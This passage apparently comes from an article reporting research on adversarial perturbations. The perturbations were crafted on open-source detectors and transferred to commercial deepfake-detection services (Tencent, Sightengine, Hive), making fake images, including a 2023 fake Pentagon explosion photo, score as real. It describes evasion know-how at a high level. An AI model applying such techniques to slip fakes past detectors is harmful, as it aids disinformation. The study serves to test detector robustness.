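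Tencent's service also made errors before any attack, missing 33% of the synthetic faces. If the reported success rate includes those faces, the attack fooled the service on at least 94% of the fakes it had originally caught. Earlier errors make little difference on the FaceForensics++ images, where Tencent's accuracy was 99% and Baidu's was 95%.

Eddoubi and colleagues tested transfer to the commercial services of Sightengine and Hive. They made perturbations using their seven detectors and submitted 50 fakes to the services in original and altered form.

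| Service | Original fakes recognised | Altered fakes recognised | Average "fake" score, original | Average "fake" score, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightengine | 33 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Hive | 30 of 50 | 22 of 50 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

Sightengine missed every altered fake, while Hive still recognised nearly three-quarters as many fakes as it had before they were altered. A single source model was sometimes enough. In one example, the researchers added a perturbation made only on Corvi's ResNet to a fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon that had spread online in 2023. Sightengine's verdict changed from "fake" with 70% confidence to "real" with 91%.

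Eddoubi and colleagues call these results preliminary because they tested few images, and they don't specify the perturbation budget. The results still show that adversarial examples made using only other detectors can fool a commercial service. Both services are closed-source, so it isn't clear whether Hive resisted the attack better because of its network, its training data or its preprocessing.
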